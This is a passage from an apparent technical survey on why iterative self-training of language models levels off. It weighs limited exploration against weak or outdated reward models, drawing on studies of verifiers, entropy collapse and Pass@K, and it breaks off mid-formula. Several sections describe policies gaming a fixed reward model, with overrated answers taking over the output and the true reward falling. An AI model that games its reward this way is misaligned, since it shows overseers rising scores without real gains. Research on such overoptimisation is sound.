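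*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory of Rad and colleagues on unit tests with real weaknesses instead of artificial noise. As the theory predicts for any test suite that still separates right from wrong on average, wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common. The theory also predicts that they should die out, but their share fell in only one of the three families of runs. In the other two it stayed flat, even when training continued for twice as long. A flat share would be expected if the tests miss the same bugs every time, though a slow decline could also have escaped detection.

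### Stronger policies make errors that are harder to detect

The acceptance ratio also depends on which model wrote the answers. In a cross-verification experiment, Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, using one to generate answers and another to judge them. The gap rose with a stronger verifier and fell with a stronger generator when the other model was held fixed. The gap was not always positive when a smaller model judged a larger model's answers.

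Song and colleagues attribute the second trend to a stronger generator's errors being harder to detect. But part of the trend is arithmetic. The filter that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gap of 25 points when the generator is 50% accurate and only 12 points when it is 80% accurate. To show that detection also gets harder, researchers have to measure the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

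Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, did so with a larger grid, in which each of 15 models judged answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solution. To compare generators fairly, they measured the rejection of wrong answers only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every right answer, its acceptance ratio could not have exceeded 3.1 for the weaker generator or 1.2 for the stronger one. The drop between these two limits is about as large as the fall that halted accuracy near 66% in the example.

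Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators more often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which makes the error harder for the verifier to detect.

Verifiers are worse at recognising correct answers when the problem is difficult. *Variation in Verification* traces this to verifiers that solve the problem themselves and compare solutions. Their own solution to a hard problem is often wrong, so they reject correct answers that disagree with it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Filtering with such a verifier discards many of the rare correct answers to hard problems that could teach the policy something new.

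With GPT-4o as the fixed verifier on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering helped weak to medium generators the most. It narrowed the difference between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For the strongest generators, filtering with GPT-4o added at most about 10 points, little more than filtering with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. A stronger verifier therefore helps less when the generator is already strong, which qualifies the other half of Song and colleagues' result.

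These grids compare separately trained models, whereas self-training produces successive versions of one policy. A few rounds of training may change a policy's errors much less than moving from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B does. The grids make it plausible that a fixed reward model gets worse at telling good responses from bad ones as the policy improves, but they don't show how fast.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

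When the scores are used directly as the reward, the differences between them matter as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores.

They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores r(x, y) over the answers y that the policy gives to a question x. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. Suppose three answers are equally likely. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both models rank the answers identically, but the first model's scores have 1,600 times the variance.

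The theorem covers policy-gradient training in the limit of very small steps. Let t be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a question by a chosen amount γ, and let V be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training questions. Then

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3).

C depends on γ, the maximum length of an answer, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. With C unchanged, a variance 1,600 times smaller makes the minimum time about 12 times longer. The bound applies to any measure of reward, including the gold reward, which is the trusted measure of quality that the reward model is meant to approximate.

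Policy-gradient updates depend on differences between scores, so nearly equal scores produce a gradient close to zero. The proof shows that the gradient can't then grow quickly enough to make up for the slow start. High variance in the scores doesn't guarantee progress, because the reward model may be ranking answers incorrectly by wide margins.

A second theorem covers simplified policies that store a separate adjustable value for every possible answer. For any starting policy of this kind, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, while another that misranks almost every pair can raise it quickly because it scores one good answer far above the rest.

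Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale before training. The table shows the two extremes of the five, the gold reward and its compressed version.

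| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner, and the gold reward sometimes fell as the policy exploited them.

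After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from a few reward models, and the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41 in similar experiments on Pythia-1B. The compressed reward was also extreme, because Razin and colleagues multiplied the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the training questions, which almost removes those questions from training. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism slows training with ordinary reward models.

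The theorem matters less for some kinds of self-training than for others. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Compressing the scores would also make no difference when developers train on the two highest-ranked correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did. Compression could matter with a fixed score threshold like the one Zeng and colleagues used. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which undoes a uniform compression but also magnifies noise in nearly tied scores.

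Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best choice of reward model can change with the policy. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models on several policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain in gold reward for a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B (0.320, compared with 0.274 to 0.280 for the others). For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it produced the smallest gain (0.097), and its reward variance was about half as large.

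The variance of the reward across a model's answers can fall during training even when the reward is perfectly accurate. With an answer key, the variance on a question is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy on that question, so it drops from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to about 0.05 at 95%. With a learned reward model, the variance can also fall because the model's answers become more alike. Progress can therefore slow in later rounds even though a fixed reward model ranks any given pair of answers as accurately as before.

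## The case that limited exploration is the bottleneck

Selection changes how often the policy gives each answer but does not create new answers. Even a perfect reward has no correct answer to select if all 32 samples for a question are wrong, and no wrong answer to reject if all 32 are correct. On this view, a better reward model can speed up the early rounds, but the gains end once every question's samples are either all wrong or all correct.

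### What repeated selection converges to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) formalize this argument in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is image generators whose users pick a favourite from several pictures and post it online, where it may become training data for the next generator. The same mathematics applies to self-training if a reward model picks the outputs.

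In each round, the policy produces K answers, and the selector picks one with probability proportional to w = e^r, where r is the answer's reward. The next policy learns to reproduce the distribution of the picks. To find the gain from one round, compare the pick with a random candidate. For a given set of K candidates, the pick has an expected w of Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ, and a random candidate has Σwᵢ / K. The difference is

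Σ(wᵢ − wⱼ)² / (K · Σwᵢ),

where the upper sum runs over all pairs of candidates. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each squared difference averages twice the variance of w. The lower sum is at most K · w\*, where w\* is the highest value of w that the initial policy can reach. Therefore

average w after the round − average w before it ≥ (K − 1)/K · Var(w) / w\*.

When K is large and the answer key scores each answer 1 or 0, this guarantees an accuracy gain of at least 0.63 · p(1 − p), where p is the current accuracy on the question. This minimum is 16 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 3 points at 95%.

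The average of w can never exceed w\*, so the gains over all rounds have a finite total. The variances must then also have a finite total, so they shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the share of answers close to the highest reward never falls. The variance can therefore vanish only because nearly all the answers end up close to the highest reward.

If the initial policy gives top-reward answers with positive probability, the loop converges to the initial distribution restricted to those answers. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions because the selector treats them alike. Suppose a policy solves a question by algebra 15% of the time and by substitution 5% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. In the limit, it uses algebra 75% of the time and substitution 25% of the time, and it never finds a third method.

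When K is very large, one round multiplies the probability of each answer by e^r and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the initial policy. This is also the solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ initial policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The solution to that problem is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of selection are equivalent to a penalty coefficient β of 1/t. Each further round loosens the tie to the initial policy. With a 0-or-1 answer key, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7, which is close to the tripling in the earlier example of a constant filter.

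Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with a generator of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely, the class proportions still became steadily more unequal, although the reward did not target any particular class. Adding real images to the training data in every round kept the classes roughly balanced.

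### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the new policy reproduces the selected distribution exactly, which would require unlimited model capacity and infinitely many samples. It also covers only a single distribution of outputs, with no questions as input. Applying it to a language model means treating each question as a separate problem, so that training on one never helps or harms performance on another.

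Taken literally, these assumptions make the theorem too optimistic to support the exploration view. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so with infinitely many samples, selection would eventually find a correct answer to every question and make it dominant. Exploration is limited because sampling is finite. For example, if a policy solves a question once in 10,000 tries, nine rounds of 32 samples have less than a 3% chance of including a correct answer.

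Finite sampling can also explain a loss of diversity that should not occur under the theorem. Under an answer key, all correct solutions have the same reward, so their proportions should stay fixed. Yet Wu and colleagues found that correct answers became less varied over the rounds. If the policy uses a method in 1% of its answers, a set of 32 samples will not include that method 72% of the time. A policy that reproduced those samples exactly would never use the method again. Real fine-tuning does not erase a method so abruptly, but repeated rounds of small samples could gradually remove rare ones. Limited capacity and interference between questions could have the same effect.

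Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, found that a small change in the rewards can lead the loop to a very different end point unless each round mixes in data from a fixed reference distribution. Without that data, if a learned reward model scores one correct solution 1.00 and another 1.01, the second eventually displaces the first completely. This matters little over a realistic number of rounds, since ten rounds of the large-K update would shift the odds between the two solutions by only about 10%. The proof of stability for a finite K requires a reference share above 1 − 1/K, which is almost 97% when K is 32 and would leave little room for improvement.

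### Runs rewarded by an answer key alone

The nine-round study by Zeng and colleagues is useful evidence because a failing reward model cannot explain why a run that uses only an answer key levels off. In their online run on MATH, accuracy rose while Pass@32 fell. They conclude that, with a fixed reward, "the model's ability stagnates once exploration halts", and suggest that limited exploration is the main bottleneck.

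The same experiments tested two other training methods, each with and without a process reward model (PRM), and the table gives the results in per cent. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 17.0% accuracy and 60.8% Pass@32 on MATH, and 36.6% accuracy and 88.5% Pass@32 on GSM8K.

| Method and reward | MATH accuracy | MATH Pass@32 | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM, key alone | 22.8 | 60.0 | 40.5 | 89.9 |
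| ReST-EM, key and PRM | 24.2 | 62.8 | 46.3 | 90.7 |
| Iterative RFT, key alone | 24.2 | 63.4 | 42.8 | 88.9 |
| Iterative RFT, key and PRM | 24.4 | 62.6 | 46.6 | 90.2 |
| Online RFT, key alone | 23.0 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 88.1 |
| Online RFT, key and PRM | 23.2 | 62.6 | 46.8 | 91.4 |

An answer key does not always reduce coverage. Across the three datasets, Pass@32 fell in three of the nine key-only results, and two of those falls were under one point. The 3.6-point fall in the online MATH run was by far the largest. With the key alone, iterative RFT raised Pass@32 on MATH to 63.4%, and all three methods raised it on the APPS programming problems, from 43.5% to between 43.9% and 45.8%. Accuracy gains also slowed in runs where coverage had risen.

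The PRM result complicates the exploration view. Adding the PRM to the online MATH run reversed the fall in Pass@32, although the policy started from the same weights and drew the same number of samples. How well a policy explores late in training thus depends partly on what the reward selected earlier. A coarse reward may cause the shortage of varied answers that in turn causes a plateau.

The recovered coverage also barely improved accuracy. The extra 5.4 points of Pass@32 came with 0.2 points of accuracy, or one more correct answer out of 500. On GSM8K, the PRM improved accuracy most with ReST-EM (5.8 points), where it improved Pass@32 least (0.8 points). Three methods are too few to establish a pattern, but if missing coverage had been limiting accuracy, accuracy would more likely have improved most where Pass@32 did.

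### A model of the shrinking gap

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, July 2025) proposes equations for the whole course of self-training. In the paper's experiments, the policy generates 16 answers to each question, scores them itself and discards those with low scores. It then trains on the remaining answer to which it gives the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word).

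The equations describe two quantities. The solver's uncertainty, Uₛ, is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary sampled answer. The verifier's uncertainty, Uᵥ, is the same average for the selected answers. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap between them, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ:

dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t counts passes over the training questions, known as epochs, and α, β, k and b are constants, with α greater than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, whose solution is

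G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α−β)t),

where G₀ is the initial gap. The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and both uncertainties level off at the same rate. The solver ends at

Uₛ(0) − α/(α − β) · (G₀ − b/k),

so, for a given starting uncertainty, a larger initial gap leads to a larger total improvement.

Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten epochs of training on three small Phi models and Llama-3.2-3B. For Phi-4-mini, the fits accounted for over 90% of the variation in the measurements (R² > 0.9). In a separate test on a 1-billion-parameter model, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per epoch, so each epoch closed about 22% of the remaining distance to the limit. A version of that model already trained with reinforcement learning improved much more slowly, with an α of 16 instead of 146.

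Sun and colleagues also measured Pass@K at the start, after five epochs and after ten. It rose for small K and fell slightly for large K. They suggest that training makes the policy's answers more alike, which closes the gap and ends the improvement.

A good fit only weakly supports this explanation, because almost any process that gradually levels off will resemble an exponential curve over ten epochs. The measurements also reflect confidence, not correctness. For most combinations of model and dataset, uncertainty fell as accuracy rose, with correlations usually stronger than −0.85, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was about +0.17. When Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini judged their MATH answers simply as right or wrong, accuracy and uncertainty eventually fell together, so the models were becoming more confident in wrong answers.

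Like the generation-verification gap, G does not measure the verifier's skill alone, since it is zero when all 16 answers are identical. If they differ, G would probably be positive even with random scores, because the last step of the selection favours probable answers. The model describes how a policy uses up the variation in its own answers, but not whether a better verifier would have made better use of that variation.

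In an experiment that bears more directly on exploration, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Accuracy on the MATH training questions ended 1.2 points higher for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points higher for Llama-3.2-3B than with self-training alone. On GSM8K, Phi-4-mini ended 0.1 points higher and Llama-3.2-3B ended 0.8 points lower. Sun and colleagues treat the outside answers as better verification, but those answers also gave the smaller models solutions they might never have sampled themselves. The test was weak because DeepSeek-V3 answered only about 60% of the MATH questions correctly.

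### Entropy collapse

The solver's uncertainty in these equations is an estimate of the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable its output is. Most work on reinforcement learning measures entropy per token, which is zero when the policy is certain of every next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless developers intervene. They related performance R to entropy H by the formula

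R = −a · e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each run. As entropy approaches zero, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a. The experiments covered 11 models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, Cui and colleagues observed 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the final gain in performance.

They trace the fall in entropy to a covariance between how probable a token already is and how much the update raises its score. The update raises the scores of tokens that led to above-average rewards. This lowers entropy if those tokens were already probable, because the distribution becomes more concentrated, and raises it if they were improbable. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so reinforcement mainly strengthened choices the policy already favoured.

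The formula alone does not show that low entropy causes a plateau, because a policy becomes more certain of its answers as it learns a task. Interventions are better evidence. Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the tokens with the highest covariance but kept the reward the same. *Recipe*, in the documentation for the reinforcement learning framework verl, reports the results. The better of two versions raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score across several benchmarks from 45.8% with ordinary GRPO to 52.2%. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. The average gain on a 7-billion-parameter model was only 2.0 points.

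Other groups obtained similar results by rewarding entropy directly. In preliminary experiments for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a stronger entropy bonus was better at preventing entropy collapse and led to higher test scores. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that the test score under GRPO stopped improving at around step 175, when most of the model's entropy was gone. Scores kept improving under a method that held entropy stable, and that method did best on five of six benchmarks.

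A low-entropy policy nearly always gives the same answer and so gets the same reward, which should slow learning for the same reason that nearly equal scores do. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) states more formally that, without entropy control, the policy's entropy limits the size of the gradient.

These interventions change the updates as well as the samples, so they do not isolate exploration perfectly. But performance improved while the reward stayed the same, which would be hard to explain if the reward were the only constraint.

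### Whether training extends the policy's reach

A stronger form of the exploration view holds that training only makes the policy better at finding solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards based on answer keys or unit tests. They gave both versions up to hundreds of tries per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

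The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about nine points at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover with a multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mathematics problems with images, from which they had removed the multiple-choice questions.

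Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the correct answer on the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from the starting model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved.

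In an analysis of only two problems, they also found that the starting model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, so those solutions were not new to it. The crossovers are much better supported, but a crossover at large K shows only that some problems became harder to solve, not that the model learned nothing new.

Lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, Pass@K improved slightly but remained lower than the starting model's. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its starting model at every number of tries.

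Other researchers have found that Pass@K rises substantially after reinforcement learning, which suggests that training can add new solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that this happens when the policy improves on small sub-tasks it can already solve some of the time, then combines them to solve problems it could not solve before.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries, so 32 samples will usually contain no correct answer. If practice on easier questions raises its success on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time, without any selection on the hard problem itself. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues rules out such progress because it treats each question separately. Chen and colleagues found some newly solvable problems, which suggests that it can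 happen, though more problems became unsolvable for their model than became solvable.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of the diagnosis by Yue and colleagues. Problems at the edge of a model's ability most need new reasoning, yet they produce no correct samples to reinforce. The paper proposes adding a curriculum to training so that these problems begin to produce a useful signal. If this works, the limit comes from how developers present questions and draw samples, not from reinforcement learning itself.

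In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) described the debate over new abilities as unresolved. Both sides agree that a question with no correct samples contributes nothing directly, so any progress on it has to come from other questions or from outside help. This narrower claim matters more for self-training than the wider dispute does.

### Mastery as an alternative explanation

Reward variance also disappears when the policy masters the task. In the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues, zero variance means that every answer has the highest possible reward, but on a single question scored by an answer key, the variance is also zero when the policy always fails. Low variance or low entropy is therefore not enough to show that exploration has failed.

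Mastery of the training questions does explain some of the slowdown. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, Phi-4-mini reached 88.5% on the GSM8K training questions, which left few errors to correct. In the long training run by Chen and colleagues, most of the training weight also ended up on questions that the policy nearly always got right.

Mastery of the training questions is not the full explanation. Phi-4-mini reached only 45.1% on the MATH training questions. In one run by Yue and colleagues, single-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 on the same questions fell. If the policy were only mastering questions, Pass@256 would have stayed level or risen. On Minerva, training moved more problems close to 100% accuracy but also increased the number that the model never solved.

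Comparing the policy's confidence with its accuracy is another way to tell the two apart. If a policy has mastered its questions, its high confidence is justified. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that runs with more severe entropy collapse also had worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. Some of the lost entropy must therefore reflect unjustified confidence.

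Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on 821 held-out competition problems. For every algorithm, the starting model's Pass@256 was 43 to 44 points above the trained model's single-try accuracy. The starting model could find correct answers to many problems that the trained models still failed on most tries, so the limit is also not simply a lack of ability in the starting model.

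But training drew only eight samples per question. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, it has an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight samples and a 92% chance in 256. Many solutions that the starting model could produce may therefore never have appeared in training. Yet when Yue and colleagues raised the number of samples from 8 to 32, Pass@K improved only slightly, and the starting model still overtook the trained one at large K.

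## The case that the reward model is the bottleneck

A policy that usually fails a problem may still solve it occasionally. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the starting model solved far more of the held-out problems in 256 tries than the trained models solved in one. Such correct answers help training only if the reward identifies them, which requires a learned reward model when there is no answer key. On this view, self-training levels off because a fixed reward model can no longer distinguish the good samples from the rest, even though the policy keeps producing good ones.

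The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the reward model has to be. If the policy gets a question right 1% of the time, and a filter accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, only 3% of the accepted answers are right. For most of them to be right, the filter could accept no more than about 0.9% of wrong answers. Drawing more samples doesn't change these proportions, and it can make the training data worse overall because more of the accepted answers then come from hard questions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of iterative training on mathematics, reports that drawing more samples per question brings in more false positives.

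A reward model may be too weak for the task from the start. It may also lose accuracy as the policy's answers change, or the policy may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

### Weakness from the start

Liu and colleagues tested their process reward model (PRM) before self-training began, so later changes in the policy cannot explain its mistakes. They sampled 16 answers to each validation question from the policy, then chose among them using best-of-N and weighted voting. Weighted voting adds up the PRM scores for each distinct final answer and picks the one with the highest total. With fewer than 16 samples, both methods did worse than a simple majority vote, which ignores the PRM. Liu and colleagues suspect that their step labels were poorer than those available for text-only reasoning. If so, a larger reward model trained on the same labels might do no better.

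The same PRM still improved training when it ranked only answers that matched the answer key. To find out why, Liu and colleagues compared the two correct answers it ranked highest with the other correct ones. The top two had fewer steps, and GPT-4o rated them more relevant to the question. A random check of the answers found irrelevant steps but no incorrect ones. The PRM therefore seems to have helped by favoring answers with less padding rather than by catching bad reasoning.

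The reward model's preference for short answers may come partly from scoring each answer by its lowest-scoring step, since an answer with more steps has more chances of a low score. If step scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the lowest would average 0.25 for a three-step answer and 0.14 for a six-step one.

The PRM was less useful with a fixed threshold. Keeping every correct answer that scored above 0.2 gave 57.5% on MathVista, compared with 57.2% without the PRM and 59.2% when keeping the top two. Liu and colleagues found that the threshold tended to keep or reject all of a question's answers together. The scores apparently varied more between questions than among answers to the same question.

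Liu and colleagues also blame the PRM for a failed attempt to add questions without an answer key, using the winner of a weighted vote as the answer. Accuracy on MathVista was 58.2% when these questions were added at the start of training, a point lower than without them. Using the true answers instead raised it only to 59.1%. On a test set similar to the training data, accuracy with the true answers was 42.9%, compared with 45.3% without the added questions. Weak verification cannot explain the lower score on that test set, because the true answers made verification unnecessary.

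Zeng and colleagues suspect that MATH is too hard for their 7-billion-parameter PRM, because adding it helped more on GSM8K than on MATH. This is a poor test, since the PRM scored only MATH answers during training. If it could not judge those answers at all, its selections should not have helped on GSM8K either, unless they helped for some other reason, such as greater variety. Measuring how accurately the PRM ranks answers to GSM8K and MATH questions separately would show whether MATH is too hard for it.

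### Accuracy on the policy's newest answers

A reward model that starts out accurate can become less accurate as training changes the policy. Zeng and colleagues point out that making answers more varied carries the same risk, because very unusual answers may fall outside the reward model's training data.

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured the loss directly in *D2PO*. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and then left it fixed. The policy repeatedly produced pairs of new answers and learned to favour whichever the reward model scored higher. The gold reward in each of four tasks was a known formula, so they could check the reward model's choice on every pair. In Word Collector, for example, the policy writes 50 words and earns a point for each of 30 listed words it includes. In another task, it evaluates an arithmetic expression step by step and is penalised for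 every departure from the correct working.

In most tasks, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell as training continued. The fall was steepest in Word Collector and arithmetic, and at some points accuracy was about 50%. If a share q of the labels is right and every pair counts equally, the right labels outweigh the wrong ones by 2q − 1. This is 0.6 at 80% accuracy, 0.1 at 55% and zero at 50%, where the labels push the policy in no consistent direction.

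One objection is that the policy may be responsible, because as its answers become more alike, the reward model has smaller differences to detect. If true quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise with the same spread, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If the spread of true quality halves, the same reward model ranks 65% correctly, and if it halves again, 58%. The scores also move closer together, although the reward model has not changed. A shrinking spread of scores alone therefore does not show that the reward model itself has become less accurate.

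Singhal and colleagues' results partly answer the objection. They excluded pairs with exactly equal gold rewards, and a reward model that they updated during training stayed accurate on the same answers where the starting model fell behind. The answers therefore still differed in ways that a reward model could detect. The updated model had seen more comparisons than the starting model, but far fewer than the 50,000 used to train the fixed model that fell to chance. Similarity between answers may still have contributed to the loss of accuracy, since near-ties remained in the data.

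The policies in these four tasks had only 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the tasks were artificial. Updating the reward model helped less in a more realistic chat setting with a 7-billion-parameter policy. D2PO therefore shows that a fixed reward model can lose nearly all its accuracy, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

### How limited capacity makes a reward model go out of date

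A reward model's capacity affects how much distribution shift matters. A model that can represent the true reward will learn it, given enough data from a wide enough range of answers. If the model can only approximate the true reward, the best approximation depends on which answers it is trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds its analysis on this point.

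In a simple example, the true quality of an answer is 6x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 300 words. A reward model that can represent only straight lines is trained on answers of 0 to 200 words. The best-fitting line has a slope of +4, so the model rewards length, which is correct on average for those answers. For answers of 300 to 500 words, the best-fitting line would have a slope of −2, but a fixed reward model keeps its slope of +4 and continues to reward length after the policy passes 300 words and quality starts to fall. More data from the original range would not change the slope. A reward model that could represent curves would recover the same formula from either range.

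In general, let Lᵢ(θ) be the expected error of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the policy at step i. Let θ° be the parameters that minimise the error on the starting policy's answers, and θ\* those that minimise it on the current policy's answers. By definition,

Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ\*).

If the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the difference generally remains even with unlimited data.

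Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by retraining the reward model on its original comparisons with new weights. For a question x with answers y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = [πᵢ(y₁|x) · πᵢ(y₂|x)] / [π₁(y₁|x) · π₁(y₂|x)],

where π₁ is the starting policy and πᵢ the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to give one answer and twice as likely to give the other, the comparison counts six times as much. The method needs no new answers or labels, because it makes the reward model concentrate on the old comparisons that most resemble the current policy's output.

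The first test of the correction was a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. With a fixed reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. With a reward model retrained after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

The correction is harder to apply to language models. The probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, so the weights can become extreme and a few comparisons can dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 and further limited their size with another adjustment. The power alone turns a ratio of a million into 1.014, so the comparisons ended up with almost equal weights.

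Even so, performance improved. On a summarisation task, an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and compared each summary with a reference summary. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 62.9% of these comparisons after training with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and 73.6% after three stages with the corrected reward model. A 6.9-billion-parameter version, trained with GRPO, improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three points.

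At each stage, the method also replaces PPO's usual penalty on distance from the starting policy with a penalty on distance from the previous stage's policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested the changes separately on the smaller Pythia model, with one random seed each.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with a reset of its optimiser and value network | 60.0 |
| PPO with a new reference policy | 67.5 |
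| Corrected reward model, two stages | 68.6 |
| Corrected reward model, three stages | 71.7 |

The new reference policy accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, with no change to the reward model. The other 4.2 points are consistent with the theory, but results for the full method and for PPO varied by two or three points between seeds. The toy problem, where the weights kept their full strength, supports the theory better than the language-model results do.

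### How selection multiplies small errors

Selection moves the policy towards answers with high scores, whether or not those scores are accurate, so the distribution shift does more harm than random changes in the answers would. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift as an exponential reweighting of the starting policy's answers. Repeated selection has the same form in a theorem by Ferbach and colleagues, where each round with many candidates multiplies an answer's probability by e^r, where r is the answer's score.

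This makes rare errors grow quickly. If all answers to a question are equally good but the reward model overrates one in 1,000 by one point, a test on the starting policy's answers would barely detect the error. Yet the overrated answers make up 13% of the policy's output after five rounds, 52% after seven, and 96% after ten. The policy's reward has risen without any gain in quality, and without any intent to deceive the reward model.

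Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this kind of gaming goes. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place. They used most of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

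They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in gold reward, R, followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

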